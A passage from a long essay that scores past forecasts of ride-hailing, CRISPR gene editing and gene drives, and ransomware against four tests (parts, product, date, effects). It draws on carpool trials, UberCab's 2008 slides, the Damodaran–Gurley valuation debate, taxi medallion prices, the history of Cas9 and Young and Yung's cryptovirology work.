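The second problem was reaching what Chan and Shaheen call "critical mass", meaning enough users for someone to find a ride reliably. A shared trip needs two people with nearly the same route and departure time. If each driver has a 1 per cent chance of suiting a particular passenger, the passenger finds a ride 14 per cent of the time with 15 drivers, 63 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 300. Bellevue's organizers split 48 of their users by where they lived into groups of 23, 15 and 10. A passenger who looked for a ride in a group that small would usually fail, and would have little reason to look again.

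Adding drivers alone would not have solved this, because the trials had too few passengers. Sacramento had 360 drivers but only a handful of requests. In Bellevue, users offered 509 rides but searched for one by telephone only 148 times, though the system could not count how often they checked their pagers. Most participants were commuters with their own cars. Giuliano and colleagues asked Los Angeles commuters what they did when their usual transport failed. Solo drivers got a lift from relatives or colleagues, and carpoolers drove themselves. Most people did not want to give lifts to strangers or accept lifts from them. In Seattle, about nine in ten of the trips people registered were regular journeys to work or classes, which suited an ordinary carpool.

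Giuliano and colleagues concluded that there was "unlikely to be a significant market for one-time rideshare services". This fits all four trials if it is limited to unpaid lifts between commuters, but it was wrong about single trips with strangers in general, which ride-hailing companies later sold in enormous numbers. Santa Clara's minibuses had already shown that people would accept a ride at short notice from a driver they did not know, provided that the driver was a professional and the bus went where they wanted.

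A paid driver also needs only to be free and nearby, not already going the passenger's way. If one driver in five is free and nearby, ten drivers are enough to give a passenger an 89 per cent chance of a ride. Such a service can therefore start with far fewer users than a carpool can, although somebody has to pay the drivers while they wait.

### What the experts expected in 2011

Chan and Shaheen finished their review of ridesharing in August 2011, three months after Uber started in New York, but did not discuss Uber. Their definition covered only journeys in which the driver was not seeking a profit and shared an origin or destination with the passenger, so it excluded taxis.

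They had studied the trials and knew that the main obstacle was reaching critical mass. They counted 638 matching services in the United States and Canada, many with separate databases that were too small to work well. Over the next decade they expected these services to share their data, perhaps through a common format or a website that searched all of them. They also expected closer links with other kinds of transport, like the 2009 partnership between Zimride, which matched students and employees for shared journeys, and the car-sharing company Zipcar. They expected governments to help with cheaper access to fast lanes and with tax breaks.

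Two companies, Avego and Carticipate, were starting to match drivers and passengers in real time by smartphone. Chan and Shaheen noted that these too needed more subscribers, and called the field's future uncertain. Their interviewees included John Zimmer of Zimride, who later co-founded Lyft. He and others disagreed about whether to rely on technology and social networks or on financial incentives.

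The review identified the right problem but expected a common database to solve it. Instead, individual companies spent investors' money until they had enough drivers and passengers of their own, and Uber still lost $2.8 billion in 2016. Restricting the review to non-profit trips was reasonable for a study of carpooling, but it meant the experts who knew most about the earlier failures were not studying the companies that were about to succeed.

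### UberCab's plan

Uber's founders set out their idea in December 2008, when the company was called UberCab and had no cars or app. *Next-Generation Car Service*, a 25-slide presentation, describes a members-only service for professionals in American cities, starting in San Francisco and New York. A customer would press one button on a phone, and a Mercedes would arrive in about five minutes. People without a smartphone could send a text message such as "pickup @work in 5".

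The plan largely avoided the problem that had made the carpools fail. The company would buy the cars itself and pay chauffeurs, so the first customer would have a driver. It would target people leaving restaurants and bars, travelling to airports or going where parking was difficult, who were less likely to have their own car with them. The founders argued that the company would not need the expensive licences that cities required for street taxis, because passengers would order cars by phone and never hail them on the street.

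They also gave three possible outcomes.

| Case | Forecast of December 2008 |
|---|---|
| Best | Market leader, with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue |
| Realistic | 5 per cent of the top five US cities, with a yearly profit of $20 to $30 million or more |
| Worst | Ten cars and 100 clients in San Francisco |

The founders put the American market for taxis and hired cars at $4.2 billion a year, with the four largest firms together holding 22 per cent. Their best case was therefore about 24 per cent of an existing market. Their realistic case implied sales of about $105 million at most, since they estimated that a slightly longer list of cities made up half the market.

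Uber's revenue in 2016 was $6.5 billion, from more than $20 billion in passenger payments, according to *Uber's Bad Week*, a set of slides from June 2017 by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. Uber counted the whole fare of its shared rides as revenue, which raises the revenue figure somewhat. By 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, although that includes food delivery and freight. The forecast of "more than $1 billion" had no upper limit, so all of these figures satisfy it, but nobody reading it in 2008 would have understood it to mean $44 billion.

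The slides describe the service much better. The founders described an app that matched drivers and customers, photographs of both, ratings after each trip, cashless payment, software that placed cars where demand was likely, and higher prices for an immediate pick-up. They also mentioned shared rides and, as a later possibility, deliveries.

Above all, they did not foresee who would drive. Their next steps included "buy 3 cars", and their ideas for saving money were used cars and cheaper hybrids. By 2014, according to Damodaran, Uber neither owned cars nor hired drivers, and kept about 20 per cent of each fare. This let it grow without buying a fleet. Behnke had ordinary people driving their own cars 16 years earlier, but only on journeys they were already making.

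| | Behnke, 1992 | UberCab, 2008 | Uber, about 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and car | Commuters in their own cars | Chauffeurs in company cars | Mostly independent drivers in their own cars |
| Route | The driver's own journey to work or home | Wherever the passenger asks | Wherever the passenger asks |
| Request | Push-button phone or computer, later a pocket phone | App or text message | App |
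| Payment | Monthly bill | Prepaid, without cash | Through the app |
| Reason to trust a stranger | Codes, police checks, first trials within one workplace | Members only, photographs, ratings | A record of every trip, ratings in both directions |
| Price | About 20 cents a mile | Below a limousine | Below a taxi, for the cheapest service in Los Angeles |

A reader with both documents could have put together most of the service that spread after 2012. Neither author did so alone, because each had a goal that conflicted with part of it. Behnke worked for public agencies that wanted fewer cars on the road, and a driver who cruises while waiting for fares adds one. UberCab's founders wanted to sell comfort to professionals, and a stranger's family car did not fit that goal.

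The plan was also slightly wrong about the date. UberCab's founders wanted to demonstrate the service on 1 February 2009, but Uber did not begin operating in San Francisco until 2010. The cheaper service, UberX, had only just begun there in October 2012, and until then the whole fleet was black hired cars.

### What was Uber worth?

In June 2014 investors valued Uber at $17 billion, and Damodaran published an estimate that month of about a third as much. Uber's service already existed and was growing quickly, so the two valuations tested how well people could judge its effects when much of the evidence was available.

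He began with the world market for taxis and car services, which he put at $100 billion a year and expected to reach $179 billion in ten years. He assumed that Uber would win 10 per cent of it and keep 20 per cent of each fare:

$179 billion × 10% × 20% = $3.6 billion of revenue in the tenth year

He then assumed an operating margin of 40 per cent and discounted the future profits to their value in 2014. The first ten years were worth $1.4 billion and everything afterwards $5.2 billion. Allowing for a 10 per cent chance that the company would fail reduced the total to $5.9 billion. Nearly four-fifths of the estimate therefore came from profits expected after about 2024.

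Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber and a member of its board, replied in July on his blog, Above the Crowd. He objected to treating the old taxi market as a limit, since a better and cheaper service would attract trips that people had never made by taxi. His examples were trips in suburbs without taxis, and trips by business travellers who no longer rented cars, children going to activities, and couples who wanted wine with dinner. He said he was not defending a particular price. If some people gave up their cars altogether, the relevant market was the cost of car ownership, which would be $6 trillion a year for a billion cars at $6,000 each. He argued that Damodaran's assumptions could be too low by a factor of 25.

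Gurley also disputed the 10 per cent share. More passengers attract more drivers, which shortens waits, extends the service area and keeps each driver busier. Busier drivers can earn the same at lower fares, and lower fares bring more passengers. A lack of critical mass had stopped the carpools, but the first company to reach it would have an advantage.

Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco. The city had about 600 black hired cars when Uber started there in 2010, and by October 2012 more than 600 were using Uber. In June 2014 Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, said that spending on taxis and limousines in the city had been about $120 million a year when the company was founded, and that Uber alone was now "a very healthy multiple bigger". These figures came from an interested party, and San Francisco was Uber's oldest market, but they contradicted the assumption that Uber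 would divide up existing trips. The evidence on car ownership was much thinner, mostly examples of people he knew and photographs of cheques from people who had sold their cars.

He told readers that demand responded strongly to price, which may have been an overstatement. Cohen and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a 10 per cent rise in Uber's fares cut demand by only about 4 to 6 per cent. Their estimate does not support his claim, but it is based on sudden price changes at busy times, so it is weak evidence of how people adjust over several years.

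Gurley was right about the size of the business. Uber's revenue in 2016 had already passed Damodaran's forecast for the tenth year, and in 2024 it was about 12 times that forecast. Damodaran had changed his mind by September 2015, when he treated Uber as a worldwide logistics company that would double its market and take 25 per cent of it, and raised his estimate of its value to $23 billion. He used the same method as before, and most of the increase came from describing the company differently.

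He was too optimistic about profit, however. In his 2014 calculation, Uber made a small operating profit in its first year, and UberCab's founders had promised a service that was "profitable by design". Uber lost $2.8 billion in 2016, and the loss would have been closer to $3.8 billion if it had included the operations in China that Uber had given up. Forecasters underestimated how many people would use the service and overestimated how easily a company could make money from them.

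### Taxi licences as a forecast

People with money at stake in the taxi industry also made an implicit forecast. In New York and Chicago, a taxi needs a *medallion*, a metal plate on the bonnet that gives the right to pick up passengers in the street. The cities limit the number of medallions, to about 13,600 in New York and 6,900 in Chicago, and owners can sell them. Bagchi explains in *A Tale of Two Cities* that the price should equal the present value of the profits a buyer expects. If buyers had foreseen that ride-hailing would take their passengers, the price should have fallen at that point.

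After Uber opened in New York in May 2011, the price of a taxi medallion kept rising, until 2013 for company fleets and until 2014 for owner-drivers.

| | Peak price | Fall by the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, company fleet | $1.2 million | About 50% |
| New York, owner-driver | $1 million | About 47% |
| Chicago | $360,000 | About 80% |

Bagchi found that prices in both cities were lower when more people searched Google for "Uber". He could not isolate Uber's effect because other things changed at the same time. For example, New York had created a new class of taxi for the outer boroughs, and a court ruled in 2015 that ride-hailing cars could accept passengers by phone.

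A larger objection to treating the price as a forecast is that loose lending and deliberate overbidding may have inflated it. Brian Rosenthal, in 2019 articles for *The New York Times* collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times* (2020), found that the price rose from $200,000 to more than $1 million between 2002 and 2014 while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders had stopped asking for deposits, offered interest-only loans, and sometimes did not check borrowers' incomes. One large fleet owner said he had deliberately overpaid at city auctions to raise the value of the medallions he already owned.

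Rosenthal describes Mohammed Hoque, a driver who agreed to buy a medallion for $1 million in April 2014, when Uber had been in the city for almost three years. He made about $30,000 that year, and could earn about $6,400 a month as an owner. Owning the medallion would therefore have added something like $47,000 a year to his income, a return of less than 5 per cent on its price. With interest and fees he had to repay more than $1.7 million, so a purchase like that made sense only if the price of medallions kept rising.

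So the peak reflects how much lenders would lend more than what anyone expected of smartphones, and the collapse cannot be attributed to Uber alone. The objection does not show that the industry saw the threat. Lenders told Rosenthal that no one could have predicted Uber and Lyft, yet both were operating in New York by the end of 2014, and Uber had been there through the last years of the boom. Lenders who read the news could have asked what would happen to their loans if passengers stopped hailing taxis.

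The losses also fell heavily on medallion owners, whom few people had considered. Those who lost money included some of the roughly 4,000 drivers who had bought a medallion between 2002 and 2014, and more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. By contrast, Bagchi cites a 2016 study by Cramer that found no effect of Uber's arrival on the wages of taxi drivers and chauffeurs. Behnke had wanted to protect taxi firms by giving them contracts. UberCab's founders noted that medallions cost about $500,000 and that their service would not need one, but they did not discuss what that meant for people who had borrowed to buy them.

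### Score on the four tests

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Parts | Passed. In 1992 Behnke expected cheap pocket phones within the decade, and the planners of the trials expected better ways to connect drivers and passengers. |
| Product | Passed in two halves. Behnke described ordinary drivers in their own cars, and UberCab's founders described paid trips on demand through an app. Neither joined the two. |
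| Date | Failed by the planners, who began trials more than 15 years before the parts and the users were there. UberCab's founders were about a year early, in a forecast made two months ahead. |
| Effects | Failed. UberCab's best case was a quarter of the existing American market, Damodaran's first estimate was far too low, and medallion buyers and lenders ignored a competitor that was already operating. Gurley foresaw the growth in trips, but only after it had begun in San Francisco. |

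## CRISPR gene editing

The smartphone and the ride-hailing app combined technologies that engineers already understood. Gene editing, which means changing a cell's DNA at a chosen place, became cheap because of a bacterial protein that biologists didn't know existed when they built the first editing tools. CRISPR, the tool that uses this protein, first edited genes in human cells in experiments published in January 2013.

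### What the tool joins

CRISPR editing combines a protein that cuts DNA, a guide that directs the cut, and the cell's ability to repair damage. The protein, Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA. The guide is a piece of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and about 20 of its letters match the place the scientist wants to cut. Cas9 cuts where the match is close and is followed by a short marker sequence, usually ending in the letters GG.

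Explorer's Guide to Biology's *CRISPR-Cas* describes two ways the cell may then repair the cut. It may rejoin the ends, often losing or adding a few DNA letters, which can disable a gene. It may instead copy a similar stretch of DNA into the gap. A scientist who supplies such a stretch with one change in it can get that change into the gene.

With four possible letters at each of 20 positions, there are about 1.1 trillion different guides. The human genome has about 6 billion places where a guide could match, counting both strands, so a random guide has less than a 1 per cent chance of matching a genome of that size. The real risk of a cut in the wrong place, which biologists call an off-target effect, is higher because genomes contain many repeated sequences and Cas9 sometimes cuts where a few letters differ.

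### From odd repeats to an editing tool

In 1987 Japanese researchers studying a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* noticed a series of short repeated sequences nearby, separated by unrelated stretches of DNA that biologists now call spacers. They had too little sequence data from other microbes to work out what the repeats did, according to *Advances in Accurate Microbial Genome-Editing CRISPR Technologies*.

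*The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016) follows the story from there. Eric Lander then led the Broad Institute, which has fought the University of California over patents on the tool, so his account is a better guide to dates and quotations than to who deserves credit. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist in Alicante, found similar repeats in many microbes and suggested the name CRISPR, short for clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats. In August 2003 he compared about 4,500 spacers with public databases of DNA. Only 88 resembled a known sequence, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other DNA that invades microbes. He concluded that microbes keep pieces of past invaders and use them to recognize the next attack. Four journals rejected his paper before a fifth published it in 2005.

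| Year | What researchers had found | What they still did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Repeats and spacers in *E. coli* | What the repeats do |
| 2005 | Many spacers match viruses | Whether they protect the bacterium |
| 2007 | Bacteria that add a piece of a virus to their spacers resist that virus, and need the gene for Cas9 to do so | Whether the system attacks DNA or RNA |
| 2008 | It attacks DNA, at least in one species | Which protein does the cutting |
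| 2010 | Cas9 cuts DNA at a precise point | Which other parts it needs |
| 2011 | It needs a second RNA besides the one that matches the target | Whether the purified parts work in a test tube |
| 2012 | They do, and a scientist can choose where they cut | Whether they work in human cells |
| 2013 | They edit genes in human and mouse cells | How often they cut in the wrong place |

Most of this work was done for purposes other than gene editing. Researchers at the food company Danisco and their partners ran the 2007 experiment because they wanted to protect the bacteria in yogurt and cheese from viruses. Charpentier, a microbiologist, found the second RNA while cataloguing the RNA of a disease-causing bacterium. The Dutch biologist John van der Oost, who first programmed the system to attack a virus of his choice, paid for the work with part of a grant he had won for a different problem.

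In 2012 two teams showed in test tubes that Cas9 could cut DNA at a chosen place. The Lithuanian biochemist Virginijus Siksnys submitted his paper first, but the journal *Cell* rejected it within six days. Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues published theirs in June. They had also fused the two natural RNAs into a single guide RNA, which made the tool simpler. In January 2013 Feng Zhang's team at the Broad Institute and George Church's at Harvard published results in human cells. In *RNA-Guided Human Genome Engineering via Cas9* (Mali, Yang and colleagues, 2013), Church's team reported success rates of 10 to 25 per cent in a common laboratory cell line and 2 to 4 per cent in stem cells. According to Lander, about one cell in a million had taken up the change with the method of the late 1980s.

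### What a forecaster could have known

By the mid-1990s, biologists knew that cutting DNA makes a cell far more likely to copy in a new sequence. Lander writes that they realized they still needed a reliable way to cut it at any place they chose.

In 1996 researchers described the first general tool for cutting DNA at a chosen site, the zinc-finger nuclease. It was itself a combination of a protein that binds to particular DNA letters and the cutting part of a restriction enzyme, a protein that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. By 2005 the company Sangamo had used zinc-finger nucleases to correct a disease mutation in human cells. But adapting one to a new target took months or even years, according to UCSF Magazine's *Genome Editing*. In late 2009 two groups worked out how another family of proteins, the TALEs, recognizes DNA. Researchers soon used them to build editing tools called TALENs,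 which were easier to design but still required a new protein for each target. *DNA-guided genome editing using structure-guided endonucleases* attributes the limited use of both methods to the labour and expertise they needed.

A forecaster in 2010 could therefore have expected gene editing to improve and spread, but mainly among specialist laboratories. The trend was too short to extend with any confidence because it consisted of two methods 13 years apart.

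The cost of reading DNA, by contrast, had been falling steeply for years. That trend did lead to CRISPR, but biologists could have used a cost forecast to predict only how much DNA they would soon be able to search, not what they would find. Mojica had compared spacers with the databases before 2003 and found nothing. He succeeded when he tried again because other researchers had added so many sequences in the meantime. Charpentier found the second RNA with the help of new, much faster sequencing machines.

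Making short pieces of DNA to order was also becoming cheaper. This affected the price of the finished tool, because a laboratory that wants a new guide can start from one of these pieces. But the falling price was not evidence that such a tool would exist.

### The nearest thing to a forecast

In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer, at Northwestern University, showed that the CRISPR system of a skin bacterium attacks DNA. Lander credits them with the first explicit prediction that people might use CRISPR to edit the genomes of other organisms. They wrote that the ability to destroy any chosen sequence of 24 to 48 letters "could have considerable functional utility", especially if the system could work outside the microbes it came from. That September they applied for a patent that included cutting or correcting genes in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up humans, other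 animals, plants and fungi. They had no experiments to support this and eventually abandoned the application.

Four years before anybody had the tool, the paper and the patent application together named the use and the system that would do the cutting, so they pass the product test. However, the remark in the paper is conditional and gives no date or probability.

The system in the two scientists' skin bacterium was also inconvenient to study because it involves nine genes. They briefly considered rebuilding it in a test tube to watch it cut DNA, but decided that it was too complicated and too poorly understood. Siksnys and his partners did not prove until 2011 that Cas9 was the only protein the system in another bacterium needed to attack an invader.

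The review article these experts published next, *CRISPR interference* (Marraffini and Sontheimer, March 2010), suggests that editing was not foremost among the uses they expected. It lists several applications of CRISPR, but not genome editing. Doctors already used the spacers to tell strains of tuberculosis apart, and dairies could breed virus-resistant bacteria, which the review calls the most important current use. Scientists might one day use CRISPR to cut RNA, and perhaps DNA, in a test tube, or to limit the spread of antibiotic resistance in hospitals.

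The descriptions of two grants for CRISPR research also make no mention of editing. In March 2010 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a four-year grant to Sontheimer, worth $278,206 in the first year, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Its aims were to find out how CRISPR works in the skin bacterium and how that knowledge might help against antibiotic resistance. The description of a National Science Foundation grant to Doudna, also in Grantome, justifies CRISPR research by the value of microbes for making biofuel and cleaning up pollution, and by the prospect of controlling gene activity. Both grants still paid for basic knowledge that editing needed, so the funders did not have to foresee editing to help create it.

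Money or time for editing itself came later. Sontheimer had a project called "Establishing RNA-Directed DNA Targeting in Eukaryotic Cells" from November 2011, according to a patent's reference list reproduced on USPTO.report. Zhang included the idea in an NIH grant application in January 2012, according to the Broad Institute's *For journalists*. Sontheimer's team edited human stem cells, according to Northwestern University's *New Route for Correcting Genetic Disorders* (2013), but seven months after Zhang and Church had published. Marraffini co-authored Zhang's paper.

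General foresight surveys had little chance of doing better than the specialists. No journal published the evidence that CRISPR was an immune system until 2005, so Japan's Delphi surveys of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s could not have included a question about when it would become an editing tool. Only surveys from the seven years after 2005 could have included one. Even then, a panel that drew its topics from the experts' published expectations would have been more likely to ask about yogurt or hospital infections than about gene editing.

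### How likely did it look in 2012?

By June 2012 the remaining question was whether a bacterial system would work in human cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus, packed around proteins. Doudna said editing was "now a very real possibility". The HHMI, the medical institute that employed her, announced that the next step was to try the tool in worm, plant and human cells. No reporters called and no news stories appeared, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *When CRISPR gene editing debuted ten years ago almost nobody noticed* (2022). Lander cites two experts who were still sceptical in September 2012. He writes that Zhang already had the system working in human cells by then, and submitted his paper on 5 October.

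The patent dispute turned this uncertainty into a legal question. The Broad wanted separate patents for using CRISPR in eukaryotic cells, so it argued that a skilled scientist reading about the test-tube result could not have expected it to work in them. The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board agreed in 2017. Noonan (2017), a patent lawyer, reports that the board relied partly on Doudna's own statements, including one about "many frustrations" getting CRISPR to work in human cells. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2018, and Venable's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Determination* (2018) notes the finding that a skilled person would have had no "reasonable expectation of success".

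The University of California (2017) argued in its appeal brief that the step was obvious, and that doubts expressed by Doudna and other scientists did not settle the matter. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, it added that several groups had taken the step at about the same time. At least five groups submitted papers on cutting or editing in animal or human cells within a few months of the test-tube result. The university made a similar argument in a later case about who first invented the eukaryotic version, saying that routine methods had been enough. Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* reports that the board again decided for the Broad.

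Both sides can be right about the evidence. Suppose a scientist in mid-2012 gave CRISPR a 30 per cent chance of working in human cells. Trying it would have been sensible even though the scientist expected to fail, because a few months of work might bring an enormous reward. Other laboratories would have reasoned the same way. A rush of simultaneous attempts is therefore good evidence that people had thought of the combination, but not that they expected it to work. Statements from 2012 are better evidence of how confident they were, because they were made before anyone knew the result, although scientists may voice doubt in public out of caution.

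### A combination or a discovery?

There is a good case for calling CRISPR editing a combination, because no natural part edits a human gene by itself. Bacteria use Cas9 to destroy invading DNA, and cells naturally repair cuts in their DNA. Scientists had to combine Cas9 with this repair process. Zhang's team also did the kind of integration work a phone maker does. It rewrote the gene for Cas9 so that human cells could produce it, added signals that carry the protein into the nucleus, and tested versions of the second RNA until one was stable.

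One can also argue from the same facts that the achievement was to discover a part, not to combine existing ones. Arthur's thesis makes every technology a combination, so calling CRISPR one does little to distinguish it. Bacteria had already joined a cutter to a programmable guide, and the system cuts chosen sequences in nature. Biologists took 25 years to get from first seeing the repeats to a working test-tube tool, and laboratories then took months to move it into human cells. Lander draws a similar lesson when he writes that medical breakthroughs often have "completely unpredictable origins".

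What forecasters could have done depends on whether CRISPR is a combination or a discovery. If it is a combination, they could usefully have specified that the missing part had to cut DNA at any chosen place and be something an ordinary laboratory could redirect in days. They could then have watched every field that might supply such a part, including the study of bacteria. If it is a discovery, nobody could have worked out when it would become feasible, because a part that nobody has found has no trend or price to extrapolate.

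Viewing CRISPR as a combination of technologies explains researchers' goal better than viewing it as a discovery, but the discovery view explains the timing. Forecasts of the parts could have shown that the tool for cutting DNA was the bottleneck, since cells already repair cut DNA and DNA sequences were getting cheaper, but not when that bottleneck would be overcome.

A forecaster in 2010 who had never heard of CRISPR could have used a base rate to estimate roughly how likely a new gene-editing method was. Two general methods of cutting DNA at a chosen place, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, appeared between 1996 and 2010. If new methods arrive at random at that rate, one every seven years, the chance of another within five years is about 51 per cent. But two cases are a very small sample, and the estimate does not cover whether the next method would be cheaper than the last.

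The forecaster could also have asked where such tools usually come from. *The Bacterial Origins of the CRISPR Genome-Editing Revolution* (Sontheimer and Barrangou, 2015) notes that most of the tools of modern life science have their roots in bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled microbes. Restriction enzymes, the cutting tools of earlier genetic engineering, are a bacterial defence against viruses, so a second such defence deserved attention as soon as biologists described it. But the forecaster would also have needed to count failures, because biologists have described many bacterial mechanisms that never became tools. Lander mentions one that had looked promising, a type of self-splicing sequence called a group II intron, which researchers had tried and failed to move into mammalian cells.

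### Gene drives

After CRISPR worked in human cells, scientists were much better at foreseeing what else it would make possible. One idea was already a decade old but had needed a suitable tool for cutting DNA.

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a gene that breaks this rule. It makes a cutter that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive. If q is the share of ordinary copies of the gene in a population that mates at random, and the drive always copies itself and does the animals no harm, then

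q in the next generation = q²

because an animal keeps an ordinary copy only if it received one from both parents. A drive that starts as 1 per cent of the copies makes up 28 per cent after five generations, 72 per cent after seven and more than 99 per cent after nine. For mosquitoes this takes less than a year or so. A real drive would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails and some animals evolve resistance.

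Some natural genes, called gene drives, spread through a population by cutting the matching chromosome, which copies them in as it repairs the cut. In 2003 Austin Burt, an evolutionary geneticist at Imperial College London, proposed using these genes to alter or eliminate wild populations, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria. His proposal depended on engineering the genes to cut new targets, which was very difficult at the time. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt, George Church and their colleagues proposed using CRISPR to do the cutting. In January 2016 Lander reported that scientists had made improved gene drives with CRISPR, raising hopes of fighting malaria and worries about damage to ecosystems.

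Burt had described a combination 11 years early, although one of its parts did not yet exist in a usable form. He could do this because he knew exactly what the part had to do and natural examples proved that the principle worked, but he could not have known when a usable version would exist.

### Edited babies

The warnings about heritable human editing were even more specific. Editing an embryo, an egg or sperm changes every cell of the future child, and the changes can pass to that child's descendants. In 2015 Doudna and other scientists publicly urged their colleagues not to attempt it in patients yet. That December the organizers of an international summit in Washington concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. At about the same time, Lander described public concern that somebody would use CRISPR to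 produce "designer babies".

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had targeted CCR5, a gene for a receptor that HIV uses to enter white blood cells, because the father carried the virus. The Aggie Transcript, a student science magazine at the University of California, Davis, reports that geneticists worried that unintended changes would pass into the human gene pool, with largely unknown effects. The summit had raised a similar safety concern three years earlier.

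The warnings named the tool, the use and the main danger. Understandably, they did not estimate when somebody would ignore them, since they were meant to prevent the event. This makes warnings hard to score as forecasts, because if every scientist had complied, a later reader might have concluded that the fear was exaggerated. In this case the warnings were accurate, but a scientist went ahead anyway.

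Heritable editing was also easier to foresee than CRISPR itself. All the parts existed by 2013, fertility clinics already handled human embryos every day, and people had debated designer babies for decades. The remaining uncertainty was whether one person with the necessary skills would decide to do it.

### Score on the four tests

| Test | CRISPR editing, before 2012 | Gene drives and edited babies |
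|---|---|---|
| Parts | Failed for the part that mattered. The cost of reading DNA had a well-known trend, but Cas9 had no known function until the mid-2000s. | Mostly passed. Burt specified the missing cutter by its function, and by 2013 it existed. |
| Product | Passed, narrowly. In 2008 Marraffini and Sontheimer suggested using CRISPR to cut chosen DNA outside bacteria, but their 2010 list of uses left out editing. | Passed. Burt described gene drives in 2003, and scientists warned of edited babies in 2015. |
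| Date | Failed. The 2008 remark had no date, and experts still had doubts in September 2012. | Not attempted. Burt could not date the arrival of a cutter, and the warnings were meant to prevent the event. |
| Effects | Failed. Grants and reviews pointed to dairy cultures, biofuel and antibiotic resistance. By late 2024 regulators had approved the first CRISPR medicine, as Dance (2024), in *CRISPR gene editing*, reports. | Partly passed. Scientists foresaw the risks to ecosystems and to children, but the warnings did not prevent the births of 2018. |

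## Ransomware and armed hobby drones

Scientists warned about edited babies three years before the first births. Warnings about two other harmful combinations came much further in advance, but the extra time did little to prepare the people who were attacked. Computer scientists described ransomware 17 years before criminals made a business of it. An arms-control researcher warned about terrorists using drones 12 years before the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, began dropping explosives from drones.

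### Extortion by encryption

Ransomware combines malicious software, public-key encryption and a payment method that police cannot easily trace. Public-key encryption locks data with one key and unlocks it with another, and nobody can work out the second key from the first in a practical amount of time. A criminal can therefore put only the locking key in the software, so experts who take it apart will not find the key that unlocks the victim's data.

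The first well-known attempt, the AIDS Information Trojan of 1989, lacked this feature. The program claimed to assess the user's risk of catching AIDS, but it made files unusable and demanded a licence fee. Its author had left the key inside the program, where experts could find it. Police arrested him, but he never stood trial because of his mental health, according to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*.

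Adam Young, a former hacker at Columbia University, and Moti Yung, a cryptographer at IBM, wanted to know how destructive a computer virus could become. In *Cryptovirology* (1996), they showed that two-key encryption would let an extortionist's virus lock a victim's files without containing the key needed to unlock them, and they tested an example under careful containment. They expected viruses, until then mostly a nuisance, to become tools for extortion, other crimes and information warfare.

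Later accounts slightly overstate what the two researchers predicted about payment. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* credits them with the idea that victims would pay in electronic money. They made a similar claim in a 2017 retrospective article, *Cryptovirology*, in Communications of the ACM, adding, "This is what happens today using bitcoin." But the 1996 paper mainly describes electronic money as something an attacker could hold for ransom. They imagined a virus that would lock the electronic money stored on a computer until its owner handed over half. For an ordinary attack, they mentioned only "a suitable ransom", and the virus would display its author's telephone number.

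They did cite work by cryptographers who had already seen that anonymous electronic money could help criminals, including the 1992 paper *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes*. A reader of both papers could have worked out the whole ransomware business model, much as a reader of Behnke and UberCab could have worked out ride-hailing.

Young and Yung gave no date, probability or estimate of scale. They also described a virus that would divide its key among many infected computers, so that the victims would depend on one another. Criminals built the ransomware industry on the simpler version, in which the attacker keeps the key.

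They advised making frequent backups, running antivirus software constantly and auditing which programs use cryptographic tools. They called the audit "perhaps the major issue". The advice about backups was right, since a victim with a recent copy of the files doesn't need the key. Auditing is much less useful now because browsers, messaging apps and disks encrypt data all the time. Security software instead looks for narrower signs, such as a program suddenly encrypting many files.

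### The missing payment channel

Some people who heard Young and Yung lecture insisted that the attack gave a criminal no advantage over deleting the files, and others said that no victim would pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book found it of "little practical use". Young and Yung recalled these reactions only in 2017, after events had proved them right, but their account fits what criminals were doing. Kaspersky describes file-encrypting software as "biding its time" between 2007 and 2010, while programs that merely blocked the screen flourished.

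The doubters had a point about the 1990s, because an extortionist who had to give out a telephone number and collect money through a bank was easy to catch. According to Open Forum, criminals still needed a way to communicate that was hard to monitor and a way to be paid outside financial regulation. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, provided the communication channel in 2004. Cryptocurrencies provided the means of payment after Bitcoin began in 2009, and in 2013 a program called CryptoLocker showed that ordinary victims would pay in Bitcoin.

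Like Burt with his gene drives, a forecaster in 1996 could have specified the missing part but not when it would arrive. The people who eventually supplied it were not trying to help extortionists. Even in 2009, Bitcoin was not ready for this use. It first had to become easy enough to buy that an office manager facing a ransom demand could get some within days, and no published forecast tracked that.

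FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, counts the ransomware payments that banks and other firms report to it. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) found that 97 per cent of the reported payments were in Bitcoin. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives worldwide estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

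| Period | Payments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2021 | $2.4 billion | FinCEN |
| 2022–2024 | $2.1 billion | FinCEN |
| 2023, the highest year | $1.1 billion | FinCEN |
| 2024 | $734 million | FinCEN |
| 2024 | $892 million | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $820 million, likely to reach $900 million | Chainalysis |

These figures are approximate. FinCEN includes attempted payments, and its total for 2013 to 2021 is $2.4 billion in the summary but $1.56 billion in the notes on its method. With either total, payments per year at least doubled between the two periods.

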